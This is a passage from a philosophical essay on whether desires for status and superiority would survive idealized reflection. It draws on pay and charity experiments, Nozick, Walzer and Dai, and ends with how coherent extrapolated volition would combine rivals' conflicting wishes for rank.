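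The kind of comparison also differs. Students with attention to spare dismissed a score that was uninformative about themselves, but university staff had no such reason to dismiss their colleagues' salaries. Reflection may remove comparisons people think are irrelevant and strengthen those they think are fair.

The pay database also showed low earners at the University of California only where they stood, not why their colleagues earned more, how long a raise would please them, or how often anybody else thought about their pay. When Nadia, the architect, went through Brandt's test, most of the facts that seemed likely to weaken her ambition were of the kind the database left out. Someone who had all the facts might end up less troubled than someone who knew only her rank, and perhaps less troubled than someone who knew nothing.

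An experiment could test whether thinking harder weakens concern for rank by recruiting employees who don't know one another's salaries and dividing them at random into three groups. The first would spend an hour a week for ten weeks discussing something unrelated. The second would do the same but also learn where their pay ranked in their department. The third would learn their rank and spend the ten hours discussing the other relevant facts, including records of how satisfied they had been after earlier raises.

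Before and after the ten weeks, everyone would choose between three real bonuses.

| Option | Bonus for the chooser | Bonus for each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | $100 | $150 |
| **B** | $90 | $90 |
| **C** | $80 | $50 |

Someone who cares only about her own money will choose A. Someone who would give up $10 to avoid falling behind, but has no wish to be ahead, will choose B. Only a person who would give up a further $10 to come out ahead has a reason to choose C. Other motives could also affect the choices. A generous person might choose A for her colleagues' sake, and a person who dislikes any inequality might choose B. But these motives would be equally common in all three groups at the start, so they couldn't by themselves explain a later difference between the groups.

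If Epicurus was right, the third group should choose A more often. If reflection weakens only the desire for superiority, people in that group should give up C but keep choosing B. The second group would show the effect of knowing one's rank by itself, and Card and colleagues' results suggest that its low earners would choose B more often than before. The researchers should offer the bonuses again six months later, since a change that had worn off by then would look more like a mood than a considered view.

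## Whether people disown status motives once they see them

The university employees who looked up their colleagues' salaries learned about other people, but idealized reflection is also supposed to teach people about themselves. Some may learn that they did things for status that they thought they were doing for another reason. In Yudkowsky's example, a woman who sees a printout of her emotions stops wanting to outlaw green shoes. Whether people would give up their status motives as readily depends on how well hidden those motives are and on how people respond when they discover them.

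### Why a status motive might be hidden

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection could favour self-deception. If people gain by deceiving one another, they also gain by spotting deception. Liars often give themselves away through nerves or inconsistency, a risk that someone who believes her own story avoids. This reasoning applies especially well to status, because people who openly seek admiration tend to get less of it. A dinner guest who describes meeting the prime minister will impress the others more if he seems to be telling the story because it is funny, and he will seem that way most easily if he believes that is his reason.

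Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this idea in 2019. They gave people an intelligence test and told some of them that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people became more confident about their results, and confidence made people more persuasive. But the experiment was about beliefs about ability, and people may find it harder to deceive themselves about why they do things.

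A simpler explanation of why people don't know their motives is that they may have poor access to the causes of their behaviour and offer whatever reason sounds plausible. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, yet nobody mentioned its position as a reason, even though they had nothing to gain by hiding this from themselves.

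If people simply don't know about their status motives, showing them the evidence should be enough to inform them. But if Trivers is right that they benefit from not knowing, they may respond with a new excuse.

### Giving to charity and going to college

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson apply Trivers's idea to much of everyday life, including charity. People say they give to help, but few donors check which charities do the most good with their money, and only about 1 percent of donations to public charities are anonymous. In one survey, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Simler and Hanson infer that donors largely want to look generous, which makes them more attractive as friends, partners and leaders.

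Each of these facts has another possible explanation. Donors may leave their names to get a tax receipt. People may have answered the question about birds as they did only because they can't picture 200,000 birds or tell whether 2,000 is a lot, as Hsee's evaluability hypothesis would predict. The economist James Andreoni has argued that people enjoy giving for its own sake, whether or not anyone is watching.

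An experiment by Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) suggests another motive, the wish to avoid looking stingy. They sent fund-raisers from door to door and warned some households with a flyer. When the flyer gave the time of the visit, the share of households that opened the door fell by 9 to 25 percent. When it also let people tick a box to refuse a visit, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent. People eager to look generous should have been glad to be at home, so many of those who avoided the visit seem to have had only this other motive. It is closer to a parity desire than to a wish to outshine the neighbours.

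Simler and Hanson also conclude that students go to college mostly to get proof that they are clever and hard-working, though the usual stated reason is to learn. Hardly anyone sits in on lectures without enrolling, even though it is often easy to do, and students are usually pleased when a professor cancels a class. According to Simler and Hanson, a year of college that doesn't complete a degree raises pay by about 4 percent on average, while the final year raises it by about 30 percent.

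The pay figures are not decisive, because people who drop out after three years may differ from those who finish in ways that employers would notice anyway. But many students would readily agree with the conclusion. They know they are there for the degree, and admitting it gives them no reason to leave as long as employers hire by degree. A donor would be more embarrassed, because she said she was acting for somebody else. How people respond when they see a status motive in themselves may therefore depend on whether they had claimed a nobler one.

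### Working for a cause and looking as if one does

A status motive can also spoil a project that someone sincerely cares about. Sotala (2011) gives an example from his own life in *The curse of identity*. As a student in Finland, he wanted to prepare for work on advanced AI, which he considered the most important issue facing humanity. He took on twice the recommended number of courses and taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed. After a year or two he burned out, and his bachelor's degree took five years, the official time for a bachelor's and a master's together.

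Later he became the spokesman of the Finnish Pirate Party. He wrote well but did badly in live interviews, and he thinks he damaged the party's cause. Then, at a research institute, he sat beside an author to make sure that the author kept writing. He was unhappy doing something that anyone could do, until a colleague pointed out that this might be why he was useful, since other people would turn the job down for the same reason.

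Sotala thinks that in each case his mind replaced the goal he had set with the goal of seeming to do prestigious work for it. The two goals usually lead to the same choices, but not when the useful work is dull, as when a charity can't find anyone to do its paperwork, or when somebody else would do the impressive job better.

One commenter objected that burning out and harming one's own party bring no prestige, so a mind that wanted prestige was pursuing it badly. Sotala answered that it depends on what the person himself considers prestigious. That may be true, but it makes his explanation harder to test, because it is easier to find out what impresses other people than what someone hoped would impress them. He might also have overworked from anxiety or misjudged his talents.

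### Disowning, keeping, redirecting and explaining away

Someone who comes to believe that she acted for status might disown the motive, keep it openly, redirect it toward something better, or explain it away.

Sotala rejected the influence of status on one decision but still wanted status. He noticed that he wanted to study mathematical AI mainly because it carried the most prestige among people he admired. He felt relieved, chose easier courses and expected to finish his master's degree. But he admitted that he kept refreshing the page to see whether his essay had gained more votes.

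He also warned that people can disown a status motive while still acting on it. A person who wants to prove that he doesn't care about prestige may insist on the least prestigious jobs, but still choose them for the impression they make. PJ Eby, whose remarks Sotala quotes at the start of the essay, noted that many readers who called the problem serious were also showing how hard they were trying to overcome it.

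Other commenters preferred to redirect the desire. One tried to get status from useful work. Another compared this to taxation, arguing that a state that takes a tenth of what people earn will collect more in the long run than one that tries to take everything, because people work harder when they benefit. The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman built the School for Moral Ambition on a similar idea. It approaches students who might otherwise go into consulting or finance, offers them competitive fellowships, and presents doing good as the ambitious choice.

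A sceptic in the discussion of Sotala's essay replied that the unconscious motive will lead people to find loopholes. This is most likely where looking useful is easier than being useful, so redirection should work best when other people can check the results. Even when it works, the desire for rank remains. A fellow who wants to save more lives than anyone else in her year still has a superiority desire, although the people she saves have no reason to object to it.

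Evidence from a related case suggests that many people would explain the motive away. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) had students compare their own qualities with those of other students, then told them that people generally rate themselves too highly. Most still said that their own ratings had been accurate or too modest.

People who deny having a status motive are sometimes right. The AI theorist Wei Dai has remarked that people avoid thinking openly about status because seeming to do everything for its own sake is better for their standing. A critic warned that nothing anyone says could count against such an explanation if people who mention status are taken to confirm it and people who don't are taken to be deceiving themselves.

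What people do would be better evidence. Suppose a charity's donors give $500 on average when it publishes their names and $100 when it doesn't. The charity could show a random half of them their own records and see what they give over the next two years. If they disown the motive, the difference between their public and private gifts should shrink. If it shrank because private gifts rose towards $500, the wish to help would have replaced vanity as the reason for the larger gifts. If it shrank because public gifts fell to $100, the donors would have lost one motive without replacing it.

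Donors who redirected their status motive would still give more in public than in private, but would move their money to charities that did more good. Donors who kept the motive and donors who explained it away would behave alike, so the charity would have to ask them anonymously why they gave to tell them apart.

### Fred's hatred and the wish for status

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives an example of a man he expects would disown a hidden motive, in this case hatred rather than status. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but he actually hates Steve and has invented the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky argues that if Fred's hatred diminished, he would repudiate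 the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. He concludes that killing Steve is not what Fred would want on reflection, though Fred might need long education and argument to see this.

Fred gives up the plan partly because the imagined process weakens his hatred of Steve, not only because he learns of it. Weakening almost any desire will make people abandon plans that depend on it. If a mother loved her daughter less, she might see no reason to pay for violin lessons, but that would not show that she doesn't really want to pay for them. The step is justified in Fred's case because he himself wants to be free of hatred. Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to check whether a person wants a desire to count before counting it, and to reflect what people wish they were as well as what they are.

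The wish for status often lacks this feature. Plenty of people dislike vanity, but few of them think admiration is never an appropriate reason to act, and many would be sorry to lose their pleasure in applause. The plans also differ, because there is no reason to kill Steve once Fred's hatred is gone, whereas a donor who paid for a clinic so that it would carry her name can be ashamed of her reason and still be glad she paid for it.

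Some status motives do resemble Fred's hatred. Suppose Nadia votes against making a younger architect a partner and tells herself that his drawings are careless. They are as good as hers, and her real reason is that she enjoys having him below her. She also believes that partners should judge one another on their work. The vote harms him, her stated reason is false, and her own principle condemns her real one, so she may well come to regret the vote as Fred would regret his plan. This gives some reason to expect people to disown desires for superiority that make them treat others unfairly, but much less reason to expect them to stop wanting to be admired.

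### The avowed ideal and the hidden motive

Yudkowsky sides with Fred's ideal against his hatred. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a general reason for doing so in 1971. He argued that people have desires about their desires, and that someone moved to act by a craving, when he wants not to be, is in a sense its victim. On this view, Sotala's wish to be useful is more truly his own than the wish for prestige that kept diverting him.

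One reader of Sotala's essay argued the opposite, that a man whose behaviour reliably gains him status wants status. The reader added that the man's complaints about status may help him get it by making him look principled, and asked why anyone should side with the part of him that complains. Another participant answered that a paralysed man's failure to walk doesn't show that he has no wish to walk. But paralysis prevents a man from doing what he wants, whereas a desire for prestige is one of his wants. Sotala later allowed that some people prefer prestigious charity work and would still prefer it after noticing that they did, and he saw no problem with that.

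A person's avowed ideals are not always better than the motives that conflict with them. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds he can't and blames himself for being weak. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses this case to argue that a motive a person disapproves of can express who he is better than his principles do. Similarly, a woman whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming may sincerely praise modesty, then discover that she has wanted to run the company for years. On reflection, she might drop the ideal of modesty and keep the ambition, as Rawls's reflective equilibrium allows.

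### Dai's challenge

A person can weigh an ideal against a status motive only if the two are reasonably separate. In the essay *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai questioned whether they are. Dai thinks that for most people, morality is largely a competition in which they gain status by living up to whatever their group admires. Many people who work on AI assume instead that everyone suspects their own moral views are confused and would like to correct them by reasoning, which Dai thinks is true only of moral philosophers and a few others.

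Dai later added that such a competition can magnify almost any value while participants believe they are making moral progress. In China, respect for one's parents became more and more demanding, until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

If Dai is right, status poses a particular problem for idealized reflection, because someone judges her desire for rank by moral ideals that the same desire helped to form. If her friends admire modesty, she will probably conclude that rank doesn't matter, and they will think more highly of her for it, while among people who admire winners she might conclude the opposite. More knowledge and time might only make her better at competing for status. Dai also wondered what would happen if people asked a capable AI to make them more moral, when part of what they wanted was to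 have fewer doubts about their existing beliefs.

Dai acknowledges that he competes for status himself. On LessWrong, the online forum where he has written for most of his adult life, people gain status by being careful and sceptical, and by pointing out where others have failed to be. He counts his repeated criticisms of Yudkowsky and of academic philosophers as examples. Elsewhere he lists status among his reasons for working on these problems, because recognition even from a small group can be highly motivating. He recognizes this motive and openly keeps it, and he is grateful to have found a community that rewards careful thought.

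His case also suggests an answer to the challenge. Mathematicians compete for prestige too, but they win it with proofs that other mathematicians can check, so the competition produces true theorems. Reflection driven by a desire for status could be reliable if people gained status by finding real mistakes. But moral philosophy has no equally good way to check its results, and a philosopher can become famous for an ingenious but wrong argument.

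### Whether the competition changes what people value

One commenter on Dai's essay agreed that nearly everyone's morality, including philosophers', rests on a status game, but denied that the game forms their values. According to this commenter, people's values are largely genetic and don't change, and the game affects only which values they pretend to have. When Dai asked for evidence, the commenter had not written up the theory and pointed only to related work, such as Hanson's on signalling.

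This theory would keep people's values separate from the status game, but it gives no reason to expect reflection to remove the desire for rank. If that desire is among the fixed values, it will survive reflection, and the modesty that people profess will turn out to be the pretence. The commenter's own ideal world, offered with low confidence, fits this prediction. It would be full of interesting events, with limits on how bad things could get, and the commenter would be near the top in whatever respects not everybody can be.

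But people can come to believe what they at first only professed. If governments banned the slaughter of animals and everyone came to regard it as shameful, most people would probably end up sincerely thinking it wrong to hurt animals, even if they at first obeyed the ban to avoid trouble. Mill describes the same kind of change in how people come to love money. If this kind of change is common, competition for status does alter what people value, and Dai's worry still applies.

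Another commenter hoped that moral truth could solve the problem. If well-being is objective and measurable, people could ask a trustworthy AI what is right, and more of them might accept the answer over time. This would help people who want to know what is right, but not those who asked only for fewer doubts.

Studying people who emigrate could provide evidence about whether values are fixed. Suppose many people move from a country where boasting is shameful to one where it is admired. Before the move and for ten years afterwards, researchers could ask them confidentially to choose between a society where everyone earns $50,000 and one where they earn $50,000 and everyone else earns $25,000. If people only pretend to have their group's values, what they say in public should change quickly after the move, but their confidential answers should stay the same. If they adopt the values their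 group rewards, their confidential answers should change too, though more slowly. In that case, a person's verdict on her own desire for rank would depend partly on who she spent time with while thinking about it.

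## Whether many separate rankings could let everyone stand high

At most one person can come first in any ranking, but there is no obvious limit to the number of rankings. A good cook who goes unnoticed in a village of singers, for example, may be greatly admired in a village of cooks. So even if most people would still want to stand above others after reflection, they might all get something close to what they want if there were enough rankings and each person cared most about the ones they did well in.

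### Why Nozick wanted more rankings

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in "Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc.", a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others. In one example, a man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else can sink only one. He and his neighbours think he is very good until the professional player Jerry West arrives. Leon Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would equal Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. Nozick thought that, for the same reason, someone who was only as good as Aristotle would have problems with self-esteem in such a society.

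If he is right, people can't get self-esteem from something everyone has. Nobody is proud of having thumbs, and Nozick thought that few people take pride in the right to vote now that nearly everyone has it. This challenges Rawls, who hoped that equal citizenship would make people secure in their own worth. But equal rights can protect people's self-respect without making anyone proud. A woman who takes her vote for granted might still feel humiliated if the state took it away from her alone.

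Nozick also doubted that equalizing wealth would reduce envy. People might start comparing themselves on something else, such as looks, intelligence or athletic ability, and then different people would feel inferior. He worried that envy could even become more severe, because with fewer differences left to compare, more people would do badly on all of them. He preferred a society whose members disagree about which differences matter, since each of them would then be more likely to be good at something that some others value.

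He offered this as a framework for discussion, not as a psychological theory, and the prediction about wealth could easily be wrong. Lacking money may hurt more than ranking low in other ways because money buys so much else. A society that compared people mainly by their dancing might be kinder to bad dancers than ours is to the poor.

Some of Nozick's critics answer that people can also judge themselves by standards that don't depend on others. A doctor who sets a broken arm so that it heals perfectly has done well even if every other doctor could have done the same. Nozick allowed for exceptions. He thought it sensible to want to be as wise or holy as possible but bizarre to want to be the wisest or holiest person alive, and he suspected that the most important things aren't suited to comparison. He thought this mattered little for society at large. But if reflection led people to care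 mainly about such things, they would have less need for extra rankings.

### Counting the places

A group of 100 people needs at least 100 contests for everyone to come first in one, and would usually need far more because some people would win several. If everyone had the same chance in every contest, about 37 people would still have won nothing after 100 contests. On average, it would take about 519 contests for everyone to win at least once.

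Placing in the top tenth is easier. A person with the same chance as everyone else in each contest misses the top tenth of any one contest with probability 0.9, so she reaches it at least once in *n* independent contests with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is about 65 percent for ten contests and 90 percent for 22.

However, energy, intelligence and a good education help people in many different contests, so abilities are not independent. Suppose half the population has had a better start in life, and each of these people has a 15 percent chance of reaching the top tenth of any contest, while the rest each have a 5 percent chance.

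| Number of contests | Chance of at least one high place if everyone has equal chances | Chance for the favoured half | Chance for the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| 22 | 90% | 97% | 68% |
| 44 | 99% | over 99% | 90% |

With enough contests, most of the less favoured people succeed at something. But every contest also has a bottom tenth, and with ten contests and equal chances, 65 percent of people will land there at least once. How this affects them depends on how they add up their successes and failures. Nozick described some people who think well of themselves if they do well at one reasonably important thing, and others who think they are worthless if they do badly at any important thing. Extra contests would help people who need only one success and harm those who can't bear a single failure. Gilabert, in *Self-Esteem and Competition*,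 reads the empirical research as suggesting that competition can foster self-esteem to some extent but strongly tends to undermine it. That is some reason to expect new contests to hurt more people than the table implies.

### Caring about different contests

People can protect themselves from failures by caring less about the contests they lose. Suppose Vera beats Tom at chess and he beats her at running. Each person gives the two contests weights that add up to 1, based on how much they care about each, and their score is the weight they give the contest they won. If Vera gives chess 0.9 and running 0.1, while Tom does the reverse, they both score 0.9. If they care equally about the two contests, they both score 0.5. If they both give chess 0.9 and running 0.1, Vera scores 0.9 and Tom only 0.1.

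More generally, let *p* be the weight Vera gives to chess and *q* the weight Tom gives to it. Vera's score is *p* and Tom's is 1 − *q*, so the total is

1 + *p* − *q*

which is more than 1 only if Vera cares more about chess than Tom does. Adding contests therefore does nothing for the total unless people also come to care about different ones.

This helps to settle an argument from an online forum. One participant thought that status wasn't zero-sum because people could find niches, such as being the best left-handed pitcher in baseball's minor leagues. Another replied that many small zero-sum games still add up to a zero-sum game, but conceded that a person can gain more than others lose by competing for positions she cares about more than they do. There are only as many first places as contests, but how much satisfaction people get from them depends on who holds which.

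Reflection might upset this arrangement. Vera may realize that she came to care about chess because she kept winning. If she also believes that chess matters more than running, this should make her suspicious of that belief, especially when she learns that Tom believes the opposite for the same sort of reason. But if she just likes spending her time on chess, she has made no mistake, and most people enjoy what they are good at.

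A bigger difficulty is that some people want to come first in a particular ranking and won't accept a substitute. Nadia, the architect who wants to be the best-paid partner in her firm, may be pleased to be its best cellist, but she will still want to be the best paid. Extra rankings suit people who want to be outstanding at something and don't much mind what.

### Whose opinion counts

Status is standing in the eyes of others, so Vera's high opinion of herself is not enough to give her status. If Tom weights each contest by how much he cares about it, he gives her chess victory a weight of only 0.1. She gives his running equally little weight, so both have high self-esteem but a low opinion of each other.

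In the general case, Tom's rating of Vera is *q* and hers of him is 1 − *p*, so the esteem they receive from each other totals 1 + *q* − *p*. When their tastes diverge, their self-esteem rises and the esteem they receive from each other falls by the same amount. A mathematician in an online debate about status described this pattern in his own profession, writing that outsiders think mathematicians half crazy while mathematicians think themselves the cream of the cream.

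If Vera joins a chess club, where people share her tastes, and all the members want to be the best player in the club, they are again competing for a single first place. A player of the board game Go in the same debate added that a ranking also needs enough people to sustain it. The United States had only about 10,000 active Go players at the time, and when five of them came to a local club, their abilities often differed too much for a decent game.

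A better solution is for people to admire skills they don't want for themselves. Vera can see that running a marathon in under three hours takes talent and years of training, and think highly of Tom for it, without wanting to run one herself. If he feels the same about her chess, they can both have high self-esteem and each other's esteem. The calculation above rules this out only because it assumes that people judge others by what they want for themselves. Reflection could well make this kind of admiration more common, since people who learned more about other pursuits would better understand their difficulty. But it would be admiration for excellence, and Tom will still be disappointed if he wants Vera to think him the better person overall.

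### Ranking the rankings

The policy writer Will Wilkinson argued in 2006 that liberal market societies already supply a growing variety of rankings. Punk rockers compete over who is most authentic, environmentalists over who buys the greenest products, and economics professors over articles in specialist journals. Anyone who does badly in one competition can join another.

Henry Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, objected that people also rank the rankings. He imagined an office worker whom everyone despises by day and who plays a formidable elf in an online game at night. The man may be pleased with his elf, but he would be happier if his exploits impressed people in bars. A world-class footballer gets invited to parties and has admirers wherever he goes, while a world-class Scrabble player is rarely noticed outside Scrabble.

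Wilkinson replied that no such shared ranking exists. He asked whether the American football star Peyton Manning had higher status than John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, and thought the question made no sense. He also quoted Julian Sanchez's memory of high school, where the athletes, hippies, skaters and computer enthusiasts each thought their own group was the coolest. According to Wilkinson, people experience status through how those around them behave. The quarterback of a winning high-school team in a football-loving Texas town feels as important as anyone can, and it doesn't bother him that Manning is better, because they never meet.

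Wilkinson is right that nobody could rank every pursuit in an order everyone accepts, and Farrell accepted this in the discussion that followed. But Farrell's objection requires only partial agreement. People who disagree about whether a quarterback outranks a judge may all agree that both outrank a Scrabble champion. If many of them do, the champion will notice his lower standing whenever he leaves the Scrabble club.

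*Some status games are worth playing* describes Congleton's distinction between micro-status and macro-status games, which helps to explain why some rankings are hard to leave. Micro-status games take place within small groups, such as an academic field or a club, while macro-status games involve a whole society. In modern capitalist countries, macro-status games depend largely on wealth, education and influence. Someone can give up chess and never think about it again, but she will keep meeting people who treat her according to her job and clothes.

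### Choosing a smaller pond

The Texan quarterback ranks high within a small group. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the economist Robert Frank argued that people care most about their rank among those they deal with regularly. A person who badly wants to rank high can therefore join a less distinguished group, while someone who cares less about rank can accept a low place in a group that offers other advantages.

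If 100 people split into ten groups of ten, ten of them come first instead of one, but ten also come last instead of one, and half are still in the top half of their group. Moving between groups therefore does not increase the proportion of high places, but it can give them to the people who want them most. This works well if people differ a great deal in how much they care about rank, and badly if nearly everyone wants to be in the top half.

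Some people are also content in small ponds only because they don't know how good others are. Nozick's villager thought he was very good at basketball until he saw Jerry West. An idealized version of him, who knew everything relevant, would not have believed this. The quarterback's contentment is more secure because he already knows about Manning and doesn't care. So full information would spoil small ponds for people who want to be good by the highest standards, but not for people who want to be the best in town.

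### Stopping one success from buying the rest

Even if people value many different things, their place in one ranking may determine their place in the others. A rich family can pay for chess lessons, a music teacher and an election campaign. The political philosopher Michael Walzer made this his main concern in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He thought each kind of good should go to people for reasons that suit it. Medical care should go to the sick, for example, and public office to those who can persuade their fellow citizens.

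Suppose voters choose Vera over Tom for mayor. The two are now unequal in politics, but Walzer had no objection to this as long as her office doesn't also get her better doctors, a better school for her children or special business opportunities. He used the term "complex equality" for a society where an advantage in one area doesn't bring advantages in others. He preferred this to giving everyone the same amount of money, because people trading freely would soon become unequal again, and groups would compete to control any state strong enough to prevent it.

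Keeping the rankings separate would help the less favoured half of the population in the calculation above. If the other half owes its advantage to money, and money stopped buying success in other rankings, everyone's chance of placing high in at least one of ten contests would move towards 65 percent. For the less favoured half, that would be a rise from 40 percent.

But Walzer's separation can't stop people from admiring a rich man's money, even if the law stops him from buying a judge with it. Some people might also excel at one thing after another without any unfair help, and Walzer admitted that if this happened, a society of equals would not be a real prospect. And his proposal doesn't ensure that everyone will do well somewhere. For those who don't, he relied on self-respect, which he said does not depend on comparison as self-esteem does. A citizen can have it by living up to what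 citizenship requires of her. Like Rawls's equal citizenship, self-respect would satisfy only a parity desire.

### Whether markets multiply rankings

Walzer wanted law and custom to keep rankings apart, whereas the economist Vlad Tarko (2026), in *Polycentric status contests*, expects markets to break them up. Tarko grants Hirsch and Frank's worry that zero-sum contests become more prominent as societies get richer. He classifies positional goods to explain why competition for some does more damage than for others, and models how suppliers respond to changes in the goods' prices. In his model of rent-seeking (spending resources to capture a benefit instead of creating one), markets tend to split the worst positional goods into competing status hierarchies and to eliminate some others. Markets also tend to turn the most damaging status contests into prestige contests, which do more good.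 According to Tarko, governments often try to prop up hierarchies that have a monopoly.

A textbook rent-seeking contest illustrates why splitting a hierarchy could help. Ten people compete for a prize worth $100, and each person's chance of winning equals her share of what they all spend. In equilibrium, each spends $9. Together they spend $90 to win $100, which leaves each with an average gain of $1. If five prizes worth $20 replace the single prize, with two people competing for each, then each person spends $5 and has an even chance of winning $20, for an average gain of $5.

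A prize for beating one rival may be worth much less than a fifth of a prize for beating nine. If each of the five prizes is worth *x* dollars, a competitor gains *x*/4 on average, so splitting the contest helps as long as each prize is worth more than $4. Splitting can therefore help even if the smaller prizes lose some of their appeal.

When admission to a few famous universities becomes very expensive, other colleges can profit by becoming known for something else, which is the kind of response Tarko has in mind. But markets can also merge rankings. Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that recordings and broadcasts let a few top performers serve everybody, so the best singer in a small town now competes with the best in the world. Markets seem most likely to create more rankings where customers want different things, and to merge them where nearly everyone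 wants the same thing and one supplier can provide it. Markets also do little about Walzer's problem, because money can buy an advantage in most of the new rankings too.

### Private worlds with created inferiors

In principle, advanced technology could give every person a world of her own in which she ranks first. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay about morality and status suggested that a very capable AI could build these worlds, each as isolated from the others as its owner liked, and fill them with new people. The AI would need consent to copy existing people, but it could create low-status people for the owner to lord it over. The commenter admitted that this might be bad and presented it as a minimum, still far better than human extinction. Dai wasn't sure how isolated worlds would work for people who spend so much of their lives competing with one another.

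Whether such a world would give Vera what she wants depends on who lives in it. If its inhabitants have no minds and only behave as if they admired her, nobody admires her. She then has no real status, just as a person who seems to climb Everest in Nozick's experience machine hasn't climbed it. If the inhabitants have minds but can't help admiring her whatever she does, their admiration is sincere but has nothing to do with her merits. Rousseau thought that praise from dependants could not satisfy a superior, and praise from people built to give it seems no better.

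A designer could create people who love chess and play it badly. Vera would then earn their admiration, just as Jerry West would if he settled in the mountain village. This might satisfy her if she wants to be better than the people around her, but not if she wants to be better than Tom and Idris, because they live in separate worlds and she would be no further above them than before. A desire for power is easier to satisfy this way, since a ruler can have real power over people even if they were created to be ruled.

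If the created people have minds, though, their interests count too. Suppose 100 people each receive a world with ten created people who rank below them. All 100 can then be first, but 1,000 people now stand below someone, compared with 99 in a single ranking of the original 100.

The designer might make the newcomers indifferent to rank, so that a low place would frustrate none of their desires. She could add that they have pleasant lives and would not otherwise exist, so her choice does not make them worse off. This is a serious argument, but it would also excuse a couple who had a child in order to have someone to look down on. They would wrong that child, even if they were kind to it and brought it up not to mind. Similarly, Kolodny claims that a servant can have a complaint against a generous master.

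The objection is weaker if the created people know why they exist, have the same rights as everyone else and can leave whenever they like. But then Vera's position is no longer secure, because they may go.

People who would enjoy ruling a kingdom could also take turns with their friends, without creating anyone to be their subjects. Vera could be queen this week and Tom's servant the next. Someone might refuse because his friends wouldn't really be beneath him. He would then be asking for people who really were, and they would have the strongest complaint.

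## How a procedure that combines everyone's wishes treats desires that conflict

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant argued against people who hoped to find a universal moral law in everyone's desire to be happy. Each person wants his own happiness, Kant replied, so if everyone made that desire his law, the result would be conflict. To illustrate this, he repeated a story about Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who fought for years over Milan. In the story, Francis pledges to want whatever his brother Charles wants, but each wants Milan for himself.

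King Francis wants a world in which Francis has Milan, and King Charles wants one in which Charles has it. These worlds can't both exist, so the kings' desires conflict even though each would say, "I want to have Milan." Superiority desires conflict in the same way. If Vera and Tom each want to outrank the other, they have the same kind of desire but disagree about who should come first.

Even if nearly everyone would still want high rank after reflection, that shared desire would not determine who should be at the top. This is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that a very capable AI should act on what people's idealized wishes agree on.

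### From one person's desires to a common wish

In Yudkowsky's account of CEV, the AI should find out which of a person's desires she wants it to take into account before it works out what she would want. Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, would leave out his hatred. Nadia, the architect, might leave out her pleasure in having a younger colleague below her but keep her wish for people to admire her buildings. If people leave out a desire for rank at this step, it can't conflict with other people's desires later.

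The AI then extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition means that the AI should model how people would influence one another, rather than treating each person as if she made her decisions alone. This influence could weaken or strengthen desires for rank. Nadia might hear from her colleagues what it is like to be below her, or she might spend the time competing with them.

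Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide to action. *Spread* means that the AI can't predict what the person would want. Vera's wish has spread if she would keep her ambition after some conversations and lose it after others. *Muddle* means that the person contradicts herself, like someone who wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. A man who wants a promotion only until he has it comes close to this. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. If Tom would lose interest in money only after fifty years of study, the present Tom may not recognize that wish as his own.

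Finally, the AI looks for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong disagreement from others. The wishes should also have little spread or muddle. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent. He thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future.

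Extrapolating people's wishes could make agreement harder to find. A forum post, *CEV*, points out that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but would design very different worlds if they had complete power. It suggests that the AI should find out what people agree on now before extrapolating. One reader replied that people have become more cooperative over history, so extrapolating first might make agreement easier.

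For desires about rank, whether the procedure should extrapolate people's wishes before or after combining them depends on how reflection changes those desires. If Epicurus was right that the desire for eminence rests on false beliefs, extrapolating first would remove many conflicts. If reflection instead makes people surer that they want to win, they may agree on more before reflecting than afterward.

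### What rivals can agree on

Suppose Vera, Tom and Idris each still want to be the richest of the three after the AI has extrapolated their wishes. They also spend a lot of money keeping up with one another, which never changes their ranking.

| Proposal | Vera | Tom | Idris |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vera should be the richest** | For | Against | Against |
| **Tom should be the richest** | Against | For | Against |
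| **Idris should be the richest** | Against | Against | For |
| **All three should stop the costly race and keep their places** | For | For | For |

None of the first three proposals has coherence, because each has one supporter and two opponents who care just as much. With only two people, the wish that Vera be above Tom and the wish that Tom be above Vera cancel out. Everyone supports the last proposal, because each person would save money without dropping in rank. An AI following Yudkowsky's rules could therefore help them end the race, though it couldn't choose a winner.

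This agreement would break down if Tom expected to overtake Vera next year. Stopping now would leave him in second place, so he might demand a fresh start or a lottery for first place, and Vera would object to both. People who agree that a race should end can still disagree about the final ranking.

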